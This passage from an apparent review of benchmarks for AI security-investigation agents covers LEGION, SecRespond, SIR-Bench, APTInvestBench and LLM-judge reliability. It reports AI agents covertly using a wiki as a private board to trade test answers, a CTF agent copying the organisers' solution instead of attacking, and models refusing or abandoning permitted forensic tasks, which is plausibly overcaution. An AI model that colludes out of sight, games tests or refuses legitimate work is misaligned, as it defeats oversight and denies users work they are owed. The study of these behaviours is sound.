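All five models recognised every real alert, but this was easy because a model gets credit for an attack if it labels any chunk of that scenario malicious. Each benign chunk it flags counts as a separate false alarm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of the 145 benign chunks.

Anand and colleagues found that the models tended to raise false alarms because they were very sensitive to unusual names, such as those of files or programs, and to large amounts of activity. Both are common on healthy machines, for instance when someone installs software. When a model did identify a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate. An analyst could therefore learn a lot from a correct finding but would first have to discard many wrong ones.

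Performance also depended on the log's format. A standard tool can condense raw logs into lines that each record one program acting on one object, which cut the longest log from almost 1.8 million lines to 3,189. On one set of ten laboratory recordings, five of which contained a way for the attacker to get back in, GPT-5 mini found two of the five in the raw logs and four in the condensed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five in the raw logs without a false alarm, but in the condensed logs it found four and raised eight false alarms. With so few attacks, these differences could partly be chance, but they are a reason not to treat either set of scores as a fixed property of the model.

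### Following an alert through a simulated company

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) measure both recall and precision when an agent searches the logs on its own. They work for another security vendor, Legion Security, and built a simulator that generates the logs of invented companies. The main one is a healthcare company with more than 300 employees and 600,000 events, including logins, emails, file operations and network connections. Each employee has habits that fit the job. Nurses usually log in around the start of a shift and rarely from outside, while system administrators often connect remotely.

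The simulator also adds four kinds of innocent behaviour that resemble an attack: late-night work, logins while travelling, bulk file operations and bursts of failed logins. A travelling executive may log in from a foreign address on an unknown device, as a thief with a stolen password would. The agent can tell the two apart only by checking who the person is and how they normally work.

A security expert wrote 74 attack templates in three tiers. Four take minutes and leave a direct sign, such as a rule that secretly forwards a victim's email. Another 44 take hours and leave traces in several logs, none conclusive alone. The remaining 26 last for days, and the intruder may move from one account to another. The simulator chooses new victims and attacker addresses for every run, so an agent can't succeed by remembering them.

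The agent starts with a short alert about a real attack and a lead such as the victim's email address. It must then work out how far the attack went, without further questions to guide it. Because the agent starts from an alert, the task is not strictly threat hunting.

Amouyal and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five agent designs, with a limit of 20 model calls per investigation. The reports contained 82% to 88% of the indicators of compromise, meaning the network addresses, domains, links and email addresses connected with the attack. Precision was lower, at 61% to 72%, so roughly a third of the reported indicators were wrong. A SOC that blocked every reported indicator could cut off legitimate services and lock out innocent employees.

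This recall can't be compared with the 3.8% in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, because an intruder may use one address in hundreds of events and an agent has to report it only once. LEGION has a separate measure for events, on which the agents scored 89% to 97%. But it counts the attack events that came up during the investigation, so an agent could apparently get credit for retrieving a record even if it overlooked what the record meant.

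Precision was lowest on the simplest attacks, at 56% and 59% in the two simulated companies. This is probably because a simple attack has few genuine indicators. If an attack has only two and the agent reports both along with two innocent addresses, its precision is 50%. Only four templates were of this kind, so one unusual template could also have shifted the average.

Amouyal and colleagues tested one agent design with more noise. When they tripled the rate of look-alike events, recall fell from 88% to 87% and precision from 69% to 67%. When they tripled the number of ordinary events instead, recall fell to 86% and precision to 65%. They conclude that adding noise does not influence performance.

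That conclusion is too broad. An agent that starts from a named account can ignore most of the other employees' activity, however much there is. The simulator also allows at most three look-alike events per employee in a given period, which may have limited the increase. A threat hunter without an alert would have to consider activity across the whole company, so extra noise could matter much more.

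Amouyal and colleagues also found that the agents did significantly better than a fixed workflow on recall and on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The workflow runs a set series of searches based on experts' written procedures, and a language model then turns the results into a report. The result is reasonable evidence that choosing each search in light of the last one helps. However, the workflow has only four versions, for account takeover, phishing, malware and data loss, while the templates also include attacks on cloud services and software supply chains. A SOC with more specialised procedures would probably be harder to beat.

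Among the other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost equal recall (79% and 80%) but very different precision (72% and 44%) when run with the same agent design as in the noise tests. More than half of the indicators Luna reported were therefore wrong, which a comparison of recall alone would not show.

The agents had most trouble with attacks that contain no single striking event. In one kind of invoice fraud, the attacker spreads ordinary-looking emails over several weeks, and the agents reached 38% to 75% of the expected findings, depending on the design. When a departing employee copied large numbers of files, they reached 52% to 72%. Every login in that case is legitimate, and the only sign of theft is that the person downloads more than usual. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to such insiders. Its agents read a simulated 51-day stream of logs through a seven-day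 window, so they have to connect small signs spread over time.

### Labels from rules and noise from a simulator

All these scores depend on knowing which records are malicious. Detection rules can label the records with little effort and consistent results. But rules can also match harmless activity and miss parts of an attack that no rule covers. An agent that found one of those parts would get no credit.

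The Cyber Defense Benchmark derives its labels from rules. Running the same rules again would presumably find almost every labelled event, so conventional software could score close to 100%. The benchmark still tests whether a model can recognise known suspicious patterns without being given the rules, which is a fair way to compare models. But a SOC already has rules and would want an AI hunter mainly for the attacks they miss, and the benchmark can't measure how well a model finds those.

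Labelling by hand avoids some of these errors but takes much more work. The published timeline of the OpTC attacks often differed from the logs by several seconds, enough to point to the wrong line. Three AuditBench researchers therefore matched file names, process numbers, addresses and other details to find the right records. They then kept a short stretch of log around each attack, usually 20 seconds. This makes the labels more reliable but also makes attacks far more common than in a full day's log.

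A simulator provides exact labels because it places the attack in the logs, but it can also leave clues that a real log would not contain. One sample record that Amouyal and colleagues publish describes a malicious event as the registration of a new login app "from attacker session". The simulator removes a separate field that marks attack events, but nothing indicates that it removes this description. If agents can read such text, some attacks are much easier to find than they should be, which might also help explain why extra noise made so little difference.

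LEGION's agents can also look up addresses and other indicators in a threat-intelligence service, which lists those known to be malicious. When Amouyal and colleagues left one agent with only this service and plain database queries, its precision stayed at about 70% and its recall fell from 88% to 83%. The agent therefore did not depend much on the other tools. In a real attack, however, the intruder may use an address that no such service has listed yet, and the agent would have to judge it from behaviour alone.

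Innocent events are harder to make realistic than attacks. Real networks contain broken software, forgotten test accounts and employees who ignore the rules, and a simulator produces only the oddities its designers thought of. LEGION deliberately includes four kinds of innocent event that look like attacks. AuditBench took some of its innocent scenarios, though only five, from real false alarms that an existing detector raised on days before the OpTC attacks began.

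CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* argues that testing with synthetic data has limited value if the data doesn't reflect real intrusions. CrowdStrike is a security vendor with a large store of customer data, so the argument suits its business, but it is sound for absolute scores. An agent that reaches 70% precision in a simulated company won't necessarily do so in a real SOC. Simulated logs are better suited to comparing two agents on identical cases or changing one condition at a time, as Wang and colleagues do when they withhold some kinds of telemetry.

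Recorded data also has gaps. In November 2026 another vendor, GreyNoise, released an index that tests 46 models on 145 problems, some of them in attack forensics. The problems use activity that GreyNoise recorded and labelled on internet-facing systems. The attacks are real, but the recordings probably include little of the everyday office work that a hunter has to sift through. The Los Alamos logs are closer to what a hunter needs because they record a real organisation's logins along with those of a red team, a group that attacks a network with its owner's permission. However, the logs have been public since 2015, so the training data of current models may include descriptions of the attack.

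## Investigating a compromised machine and writing the report

Besides finding the malicious records, an investigator needs to tell the machine's owner how the intruder got in, what the intruder changed and how to repair the machine. Some benchmarks therefore require a written report and leave its contents up to the agent.

Matching against an answer key doesn't work for such reports, and human experts take a long time to grade them. In SecRespond, a full round of grading covers more than 6,000 items.

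Most researchers use an LLM judge instead, and the result then depends on the prompt. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) contains two simple prompts for judging reports by an agent that inspects an organisation's security settings. One allows only "Pass" or "Fail". The other requires scores from one to five on whether the claims are supported, the report is complete and the findings are specific enough to act on. Both prompts describe the system, but the judge has to work out what a good report would contain.

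A rubric, such as SecRespond's list of checkpoints, lets experts settle that question in advance. But splitting the task into small items doesn't by itself make a judge more accurate. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level research reports, found that LLM judges agreed less with human experts after the researchers split the general criteria into many small ones. Agreement was highest after they added experts' guidance on what to look for in each task.

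### Ten servers after a break-in

Wang and colleagues built SecRespond around ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows. They chose the attacks after studying data from 372 servers that real intruders had compromised. They then attacked each server over the network instead of planting malicious files by hand, so the traces came from the attack itself. In all eight Linux cases the intruder ends up running a program that mines cryptocurrency, which limits the variety of the set.

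The agent gets the alerts, a read-only copy of the disk, and the results of scans for vulnerable software and unsafe settings, but no memory dump or network capture. Only 30% to 40% of the intruder's actions set off an alert, and the rest left just changed files and settings.

The agent uses this material to write four reports, on the intrusion, the vulnerable software, the unsafe settings and the repairs, and keeps a log of its progress. The rubric has 280 checkpoints, between 20 and 45 per server. Each is worth up to three points for detecting a problem and up to two for planning its repair, although some are graded only on detection or only on planning.

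Wang and colleagues tested 23 models in the same harness. The table shows scores for ten of them, in per cent. The last two columns give detection scores, one for traces such as malicious files, programs and network addresses, and the other for mechanisms that let an intruder back in. The last row is a conventional scanner, which searches the disk for known malware and other known patterns.

| System | Detection | Planning | Files, programs, addresses | Ways back in |
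|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79 | 66 | 85 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 58 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78 | 54 | 84 | 79 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 59 | 84 | 68 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 76 | 59 | 88 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 53 | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 36 | 78 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 61 | 73 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 32 | 65 | 49 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52 | 33 | 62 | 38 |
| Conventional scanner | – | – | 44 | 2 |

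Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. That average covers only nine servers, because the model refused to work on the tenth. It also combines two scores that Wang and colleagues say in their dataset instructions should stay separate. No model found and repaired everything on any server. Newer models have come out since the paper appeared in July 2026.

### Detecting a problem and planning its repair

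Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. The gap was 35 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smallest of any model. The models usually got the first step right, such as stopping the mining program. They then left out the rest, such as changing stolen passwords, blocking the connection to the intruder or checking that the server's normal services still worked.

These omissions would matter in a real incident, but the scoring also contributes to the gap. Half of the planning points are for completeness, and the judges' instructions define a complete plan as one that covers verification, unusual cases and side effects. A plan that gave the correct repair for every problem but covered none of these would score only 50%. The agent's instructions for the Linux cases call for a structured, prioritized plan and don't mention verification.

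Wang and colleagues also gave some models a written routine based on the experience of a professional response team, along with templates for the report and the plan. The routine contained no answers, but GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. Such a large gain suggests that the model could already describe many of the missing steps but hadn't identified them as part of the plan. On another server, however, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points, probably because it stopped searching at the end of the routine.

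Problems that no alert had exposed were harder to find. Detection averaged 75.4% across all the models for files, programs and addresses, but 58.8% for ways for the intruder to get back in, many of which do nothing visible until someone restarts the machine or logs in. On one server, the intruder had set up three ways to restart the mining program. All 23 models found the scheduled job, which an alert had pointed to, but 15 completely missed a command hidden in .bashrc (a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a command line), which no alert had mentioned.

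The models still did far better than the scanner, which found almost none of these mechanisms. But SecRespond mainly measures recall. A judge can deduct points for invented evidence or dangerous advice, but the published rules have no general penalty for calling a harmless program malicious. An agent that flagged half the software on the server might therefore score well while leaving the owner with a lot of needless work.

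### Grading one checkpoint

The command in .bashrc has its own checkpoint, and GPT-5.4 was one of the eight models that found it. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, used the same rubric.

Each judge first gives one detection point if the problem appears in the reports, a second if the agent cites specific evidence, such as the path of the file, and a third if the agent correctly connects the command to the attack. The judge then gives the repair plan one point if it is technically correct and another if it is complete. The judge has to quote the report to justify its scores.

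GPT-5.4 averaged 2.67 out of 3 (89%) for detection and 1.67 out of 2 (83%) for planning. Each judge gives whole points, so in each category two of the three judges must have given full marks and the other one point less.

The server has 23 checkpoints that count towards detection and 17 that count towards planning, so the one detection point missing from one judge lowered GPT-5.4's detection score for the server by about half a percentage point, and its overall score by a tenth of that. Occasional mistakes by a judge make little difference at this scale, but the same mistake repeated on every report could change the scores considerably.

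The overall score weights every server equally, however many checkpoints it has, so a checkpoint on the server with 20 counts more than twice as much as one on the server with 45.

The judges may credit only what the agent has written down. Claude Opus 4.7 got full detection marks for all three ways of restarting the mining program, but averaged only 0.67 out of 3 on a separate checkpoint for searching the whole server for such mechanisms. It may have searched thoroughly and reported only what it found. Omitting the rest of the search would still be a weakness in a forensic report, because a reader needs to know where the investigator looked, but it is a different problem from not searching.

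### Real incidents replayed in the cloud

An agent can also produce a plausible report by rephrasing the alert it was given. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) calls this alert parroting and was designed to expose it. The team, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), started from 129 anonymised patterns of incidents that AWS security staff had handled.

Their software rebuilds the cloud systems involved in each incident and replays the attack on them. A language model then creates variations by changing details such as names, regions and times, and sometimes the attacker's technique. Engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15%. The resulting 794 cases include 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms. The evidence comes mainly from CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services.

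SIR-Bench measures whether the agent can tell real attacks from false alarms, how many new findings it makes, and whether it uses the tools that the case calls for. A finding counts as new only if it was absent from the alert, adds independent evidence and required the agent to use a tool. The tested agent used all the tools called for in every case, so the last measure would not separate it from another strong agent.

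An LLM judge checks whether the evidence supports the agent's verdict. It assumes that nothing happened unless the agent provides concrete evidence that something did, so an agent gets no credit for calling an alert real just because alerts of that kind usually are. The rule is presumably less useful for false alarms, because an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating it reaches the same verdict the judge assumes by default.

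Begimher and colleagues match the agent's findings to the expected ones using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. They count a match when the score exceeds 0.42. They had tried using the judge for this, but human graders often disagreed with its decisions. ROUGE-L takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it ignores meaning. For example, "The account was used from abroad" and "the account was not used from abroad" differ by one word and would count as a match.

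The only agent they tested was their own, running on a model they don't name. It recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. It made an average of 5.67 new findings per case, but these covered only 41.9% of those the engineers expected from a thorough investigation. Grading only the agent's verdicts would therefore have made it look much better.

Some of the totals don't match the results for the four types of attack. Those results imply that the agent rejected about 69% of the false alarms. Coverage of new findings was 41.9% for the best type and between 18% and 36% for the others, so the overall average can't also be 41.9%. It would be about 34% if every case counted equally.

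Coverage was lowest, at 18%, for attacks in which the intruder ran a malicious file. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to the limits of CloudTrail, which doesn't record what happens inside a machine. But their engineers were supposed to remove any finding that the available evidence could not support, so either they left some unsupported findings in or the agent missed evidence it had.

The results can't show whether this agent is good without a second one to compare it with. Begimher and colleagues instead compare it with AWS's human analysts, who typically recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. But those figures come from everyday work under time pressure, and the analysts didn't investigate these 794 cases.

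### Repeating an investigation of AI agents

Answers can also come from an investigation that people have already carried out. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective discovered the activity. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents had used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

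A few days after the collective published its report and data, another group turned them into MessageBoardAuditBench, described in *How good are slop-vestigators?* The task is similar to SecRespond's, although no one had broken into a machine the way its intruders did. The agent gets the wiki's content and site records and has to explain what happened and why, with no hint of what to look for.

The group took 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that the data could not support. Claude Fable 5.1 scores each report from 0 to 1 on each of the remaining 38. The group then converts each score *s* to 2*s* − 1, with negative results set to zero, so vague matches earn no credit and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.6. Coverage of the findings makes up 70% of the final score. The other 30% depends on how well the report's opening summary conveys the main story.

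Twelve models each had three attempts at each of three time limits. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. The post's opening summary describes the top result as covering up to 51% of the findings, but 51.5% is the combined score, so coverage may have been higher or lower. In all of its two-hour runs and two of its three half-hour runs, Opus 5 declined to continue partway through, and the older Opus 4.8 took over.

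Agents usually scored higher with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% after ten minutes, 38.8% after half an hour and 48.6% after two hours. But GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with half an hour. There were only three runs for each limit, so chance might explain a small drop.

The limit of 3,000 words also lowered some models' scores. The group had asked an agent to count the prose in the human report, but it stopped partway through and counted about 2,500 words instead of about 5,000. When the group later asked for longer reports, scores rose by three points on average, and GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six. Astra had evidently found things that it left out of the shorter report. Choosing what to leave out is part of an investigator's job, but a low score doesn't show whether a model failed to find something or chose not to mention it.

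OpenAI's models often recognised that a swarm of AI agents was at work, but they were much less likely than other models to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI company. One might naturally suspect that they were protecting OpenAI.

To test this, the group replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" in the data with "Anthropic" and "Claude", and swapped the agents' Microsoft network addresses for Amazon ones. If the models had been protecting their own developer, they should have named Anthropic more often than they had named OpenAI. On average, they named the company about as rarely as before. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed the swarm to a company somewhat more often in the altered version (24% against 15%), but the group found no statistically significant evidence that the models favored a particular company.

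The models may need more evidence before they accuse anyone. In reply to a comment on the post, the group put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. Another commenter suggested that Astra might have recognised its own writing style in the messages despite the new names. The group thought this unlikely. It had considered testing the idea by having every message paraphrased, but decided that this would be expensive and hard to do well.

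The agent gets a fixed set of data that is known to support the findings, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest parts of such an investigation. As a commenter pointed out, real investigators also have to notice that records are missing, ask for them and decide which ones to trust. The human report is also public and widely discussed, so models trained after September 2026 may already know what happened.

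### Errors by the judges

Even with a shared, detailed rubric, any two of SecRespond's three LLM judges gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of the checkpoints. The GPT judge was the strictest. Averaging the three scores can't remove a bias that all three share, such as the known tendency of LLM judges to favour long or neatly structured answers.

A high rate of agreement may also mean less than it seems to. Suppose two judges each mark 90% of the checkpoints as missed. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

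κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two judges actually agreed on 91% of the checkpoints, kappa would be only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement can change whether an LLM judge meets a study's threshold. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written situation reports for humanitarian work, compared four LLM judges with human labels. All four reached the study's threshold of 0.7 on simple agreement, but only one reached it on kappa.

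*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which LLM judges recognised and preferred their own output, and later work that traced the preference partly to the text's familiarity. All three of SecRespond's judges were also among the 23 models tested, and one came first. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' scores for each family of models and found that no judge noticeably favoured its own. The Gemini models scored low even though one judge was a Gemini model, which fits that finding.

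MessageBoardAuditBench is more exposed to judge bias, because its only judge and its top-scoring model both come from Anthropic. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by three points, so a slight preference for Anthropic's style could have put it first. A second judge from another company would be an easy way to check.

Judges may also reward an agent for repeating an alert. SIR-Bench guards against this by counting new findings separately. SecRespond's main score doesn't separate them, so an agent could earn some detection points by restating the alerts, including the point for evidence if an alert names the file. The scores for ways back in better reflect independent investigation, although alerts exposed some of those too.

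The best way to test an LLM judge is to compare its scores with those of people who grade the same reports without seeing them. The benchmarks made this comparison in very different ways. The table includes LEGION, in which Amouyal and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide whether a report contained the expected conclusions.

| Benchmark | What people graded | Without seeing the automatic result? | Agreement |
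|---|---|---|---|
| SecRespond | 60 checkpoints, each in ten runs | Yes | Weighted kappa of 0.94 |
| SIR-Bench | A random sample of reports | Yes, but the matching rule was fitted to their grades | 91.3% of findings |
| MessageBoardAuditBench, findings | 30 scores for one report | No | 87% within 0.1 |
| MessageBoardAuditBench, summaries | 36 summaries | Yes | 91% of clear preferences |
| LEGION | 100 of the judge's decisions | Apparently not | 98% |

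SecRespond's check is the most convincing because the expert graded blind, the sample covered all ten servers, and the weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, so they probably didn't inflate the scores. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found the same tendency in another field, where LLM judges nearly always agreed when human experts said a report failed a criterion, but less often when the experts said it met one.

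The 98% for LEGION is less impressive than it looks, because people who review a judge's decision may accept a reasonable-sounding verdict that they would not have reached themselves. The MessageBoardAuditBench group admits that it saw the judge's scores for the findings and adjusted them where it disagreed. SIR-Bench's 91.3% is probably a little high as well, because Begimher and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.42 to maximise agreement with their human graders. Testing that cut-off on new reports would have given a fairer figure.

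Human graders are not a perfect standard either, and SecRespond used only one. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experienced financial analysts and three LLM judges graded more than 4,000 rubric items. The analysts agreed with one another 81% of the time and with the LLM judges 85% of the time, so an LLM judge that disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

None of these comparisons can reveal a mistake in the rubric, because the people and the judges worked from the same list of expected findings. An agent that finds a real trace missing from the list gets no credit for it. Writing such a list also takes judgment. When pairs of engineers labelled the new findings for SIR-Bench, about a fifth of the findings that either engineer listed were missing from the other's list.

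## Checking that conclusions rest on evidence

An agent can reach the right conclusion by guessing, remembering a published account of the attack or repeating the alert. It can also find the decisive records but cite others that don't support the conclusion. A grader that only compares conclusions with the ground truth gives full credit in all these cases.

A lucky guess does limited harm in a capture-the-flag contest, where the organisers know the right flag and nobody has to rely on how a contestant found it. Readers of a forensic report may use it to decide which machines to rebuild or whether to dismiss an employee. They have no answer key, so they can check a conclusion only by tracing it back to the records, and they can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

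### Flags without an attack

A correct flag is weaker proof of skill than it seems, even in a contest. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges, some from Cybench. The agents obtained 1,056 flags. Two language models separately used the logs to reconstruct how the agent got each flag, and people decided the cases in which the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning.

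For 72.9% of the flags, the agent had attacked the target. For another 10.9%, it had worked out the flag by reasoning alone, and the reviewers confirmed the derivation. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these flags (151) were stored where the agent could read them, and 17 came from the model's memory or an outside source. One agent could not reach its target, so it found the organisers' solution online and took the flag from there.

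When only executed attacks count, the six models' scores fall by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and their ranking changes. The paper gives these falls in per cent, but they match its totals only as percentage points. The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench, so subtracting a fixed share would not correct published scores. These shares are approximate. Security researchers who judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the flag appeared without a demonstrated attack.

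### Records that are enough together

For investigations, the simplest safeguard is to have an LLM judge require specific details. In LEGION, Amouyal and colleagues tell the judge to accept a finding only if the report supports it with details such as addresses, times or tool output. Speculation and restated alerts get no credit. But the judge's prompt contains the report and the expected findings, not the logs, so the judge could accept a finding supported by a plausible but invented timestamp.

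APTInvestBench, the source of the APT27 case, replaces the judge with software that looks up each cited record by its identifier. To build the benchmark, Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 reports on skilled intruders and reconstructed 56 attacks, with 523 separate actions. Traces of these attacks make up less than 0.07% of the 16.4 million records.

Each action has a rule listing the facts the records must establish. Of the actions that the full logs can establish, 70.1% need at least two records, as did the creation of the malicious page in the APT27 case. For 63.4%, more than one set of records is enough, and any of those sets earns the same credit.

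Some rules also involve timing. One covers repeated contact between a computer and an outside server. A single web request can't show that contact was regular, so the rule requires at least three, spread over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. Requests at 10:48:09, 10:52:09 and 10:55:00 pass, because the gaps are about 240 and 171 seconds. In another case with such a rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro cited three requests with gaps of about 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, a ratio of 4.1, and got no credit, although its searches had also returned a set that would have passed.

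Organisations differ in which logs they keep and for how long, so each attack comes in up to seven versions that differ only in the available logs. Some versions don't suit some attacks, so there are 370 cases rather than 392. In the table, "recoverable" is the percentage of actions that the available logs can establish, measured on the ten attacks in the main experiments. The last two columns give the percentage of recoverable actions for which GPT-6 Astra retrieved and cited sufficient evidence.

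| Version | Logs the agent can search | Recoverable | Retrieved | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 97.3 | 80.3 | 50.8 |
| Machines only | Records made on the computers themselves | 85.3 | 79.5 | 56.8 |
| Network only | Records of network traffic | 37.3 | 77.8 | 55.6 |
| Short retention | Four to eight hours, depending on the type of log | 65.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Sampling | Everything except about half of the network activity | 94.7 | 74.2 | 38.7 |
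| Targeted deletion | Everything except records needed to establish one chosen action | 85.3 | 79.2 | 56.3 |
| Harmless deletion | Everything except an equal number of innocent records | 97.3 | 71.8 | 38.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores come from a somewhat different set of cases in each row, so they don't show how much each change in the logs helped or hurt it. The column of recoverable actions is more informative, because it shows that even the most skilled investigator could establish little more than a third of what happened from network logs alone.

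### Where the evidence gets lost

The same sufficiency test works at three points in an investigation. A set of records establishes an action if it contains every record in at least one of that action's sufficient sets. Wang and colleagues apply this test to the records in the logs, to those that the agent's searches returned and to those that its report cites. This gives four counts:

- *N* is the number of actions in the attack.
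- *R* is the number that the available logs can establish (the recoverable actions).
- *O* is the number for which the agent retrieved sufficient evidence.
- *K* is the number for which its report cites sufficient evidence.

Each count includes only actions that also belong to the one before it, so the share of the whole attack that the report establishes is a product of three rates:

*K*/*N* = (*R*/*N*) × (*O*/*R*) × (*K*/*O*).

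Suppose an attack has 20 actions. The logs can establish 16 of them, the agent retrieves sufficient evidence for 10, and its report cites sufficient evidence for 6. Then

6/20 = (16/20) × (10/16) × (6/10) = 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The agent's report establishes 6 of the attack's 20 actions, or 30%. Four others could not have been established without better logging. The agent missed the evidence for six more in its searches, and it retrieved evidence for the remaining four but did not cite enough of it in the report. If it had cited everything it retrieved, it would have scored 50%. If it had retrieved all the available evidence but still cited enough for only 60% of those actions, it would have scored 48%. Better reporting would therefore help this agent about as much as better searching, which the 30% score alone does not show.

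The benchmark's main score is *K*/*R*, here 6/16 or 37.5%, because an agent can't be expected to prove what the logs don't contain. The identity holds for counts summed over all cases, but generally not for averages of per-case percentages. A record counts as retrieved once its identifier appears in a search result, even with a shortened preview, so *O* doesn't measure whether the model read or understood the evidence.

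Wang and colleagues ran 11 models in the Codex harness on ten of the 56 attacks. The table combines all seven versions and gives each rate as a percentage.

| Model | Retrieved (*O*/*R*) | Kept in the report (*K*/*O*) | Cited (*K*/*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 | 63.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 60.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7 | 66.9 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.8 | 64.6 | 30.2 |
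| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6 | 55.8 | 27.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 19.4 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

On average, the models retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the recoverable actions and cited it for 25.0%. The four older MiniMax models lowered both averages. The other seven averaged 57% for retrieval and 36% for citation, so the overall averages reflect the choice of models as much as what agents can do.

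With the full logs, GPT-6 Astra retrieved sufficient evidence for 49 of the 61 recoverable actions (80.3%). The compulsory searches for the three initial alerts would have produced sufficient evidence for only 16.4%, so most of the evidence came from searches it chose to run. It cited sufficient evidence for 31 of the actions (50.8%).

Across all the models, reports cited sufficient evidence for 42.8% of the actions that a single record could establish, but for only 11.6% of those that needed a particular pair of records. Each model had 43 cases with at least three recoverable actions. GPT-5.6 Sol proved every recoverable action in two of these cases, and the other models did so in none.

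### Losses behind a steady total

A steady total can hide large changes in what a report proves. Wang and colleagues compared the models' reports on the full logs with their reports on the machines' own records, using only the 41 actions that could be established from both versions. Across 11 models, this gave 451 pairs of a model and an action. The share of pairs with sufficient citations fell from 27.5% to 25.9%, which looks like almost no change.

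But the reports did not cover the same actions. Of the 124 pairs with sufficient citations under the full logs, 44 (35.5%) lost them, while another 37 pairs gained them, offsetting most of the loss in the total. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent had not retrieved enough evidence. In the other 12, it had retrieved enough but not cited it. If an organisation needs to know whether an intruder stole a particular file, a better account of something else doesn't make up for a missing answer.

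It is less clear that the change in telemetry caused these losses. The two reports in each pair came from separate runs, and the published analysis doesn't measure how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same case. The version that deletes only harmless records provides a rough comparison, and 21 of its 81 pairs (26%) also lost sufficient citations. That comparison uses fewer attacks, but it suggests that much of the 35.5% may be ordinary variation between runs. An agent that proves different parts of the same attack in different runs is still a problem, but more telemetry wouldn't solve it.

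Some losses clearly came from agents failing to adapt. In one run on APT27 without network logs, an agent searched for a missing web-access log and never found the machine records that showed which program had created the malicious page. Those records were identical in the full version, where the agent had found them.

The score also does not penalize surplus citations. An agent that attached every record it retrieved to some action would lose none of its evidence in the report, and *K* would equal *O*. One harness in the study, Ref-ReAct, already tended to do this. With MiniMax-M3, it retrieved less than Codex (36.5% against 42.8%) but scored higher on sufficient citations (32.3% against 29.6%). It also cited about 15 records for every action it proved, compared with seven for Codex. When Wang and colleagues randomly cut the citations to the same number for each harness, Ref-ReAct dropped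 from first place to last. A reader should therefore look at the number of citations along with the score, since someone has to check them all.

### Citing records the agent had not opened

Public blockchains make citations easier to check, because anyone can look up every recorded payment and nobody can quietly delete one. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) uses them to test agents that trace stolen cryptocurrency. Its 31 evaluated tasks are based on the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit and follow the money for 90 days on the Ethereum and Bitcoin ledgers.

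The agent gets some starting points and a limited number of queries. It must report each movement of funds and cite the ledger records that establish it. When the thieves moved money from one blockchain to another, for example, it must cite both the deposit on the first and the payout on the second.

A program then checks each reported operation against its cited records. The operation is valid if the records establish it, invalid if they contradict it or the report breaks the rules for describing operations, and indeterminate if evidence is missing. The last two are separate because a missing record doesn't show that a payment never took place. The program doesn't use the hidden reference answer, so an agent can prove an operation with different records from the ones the researchers chose.

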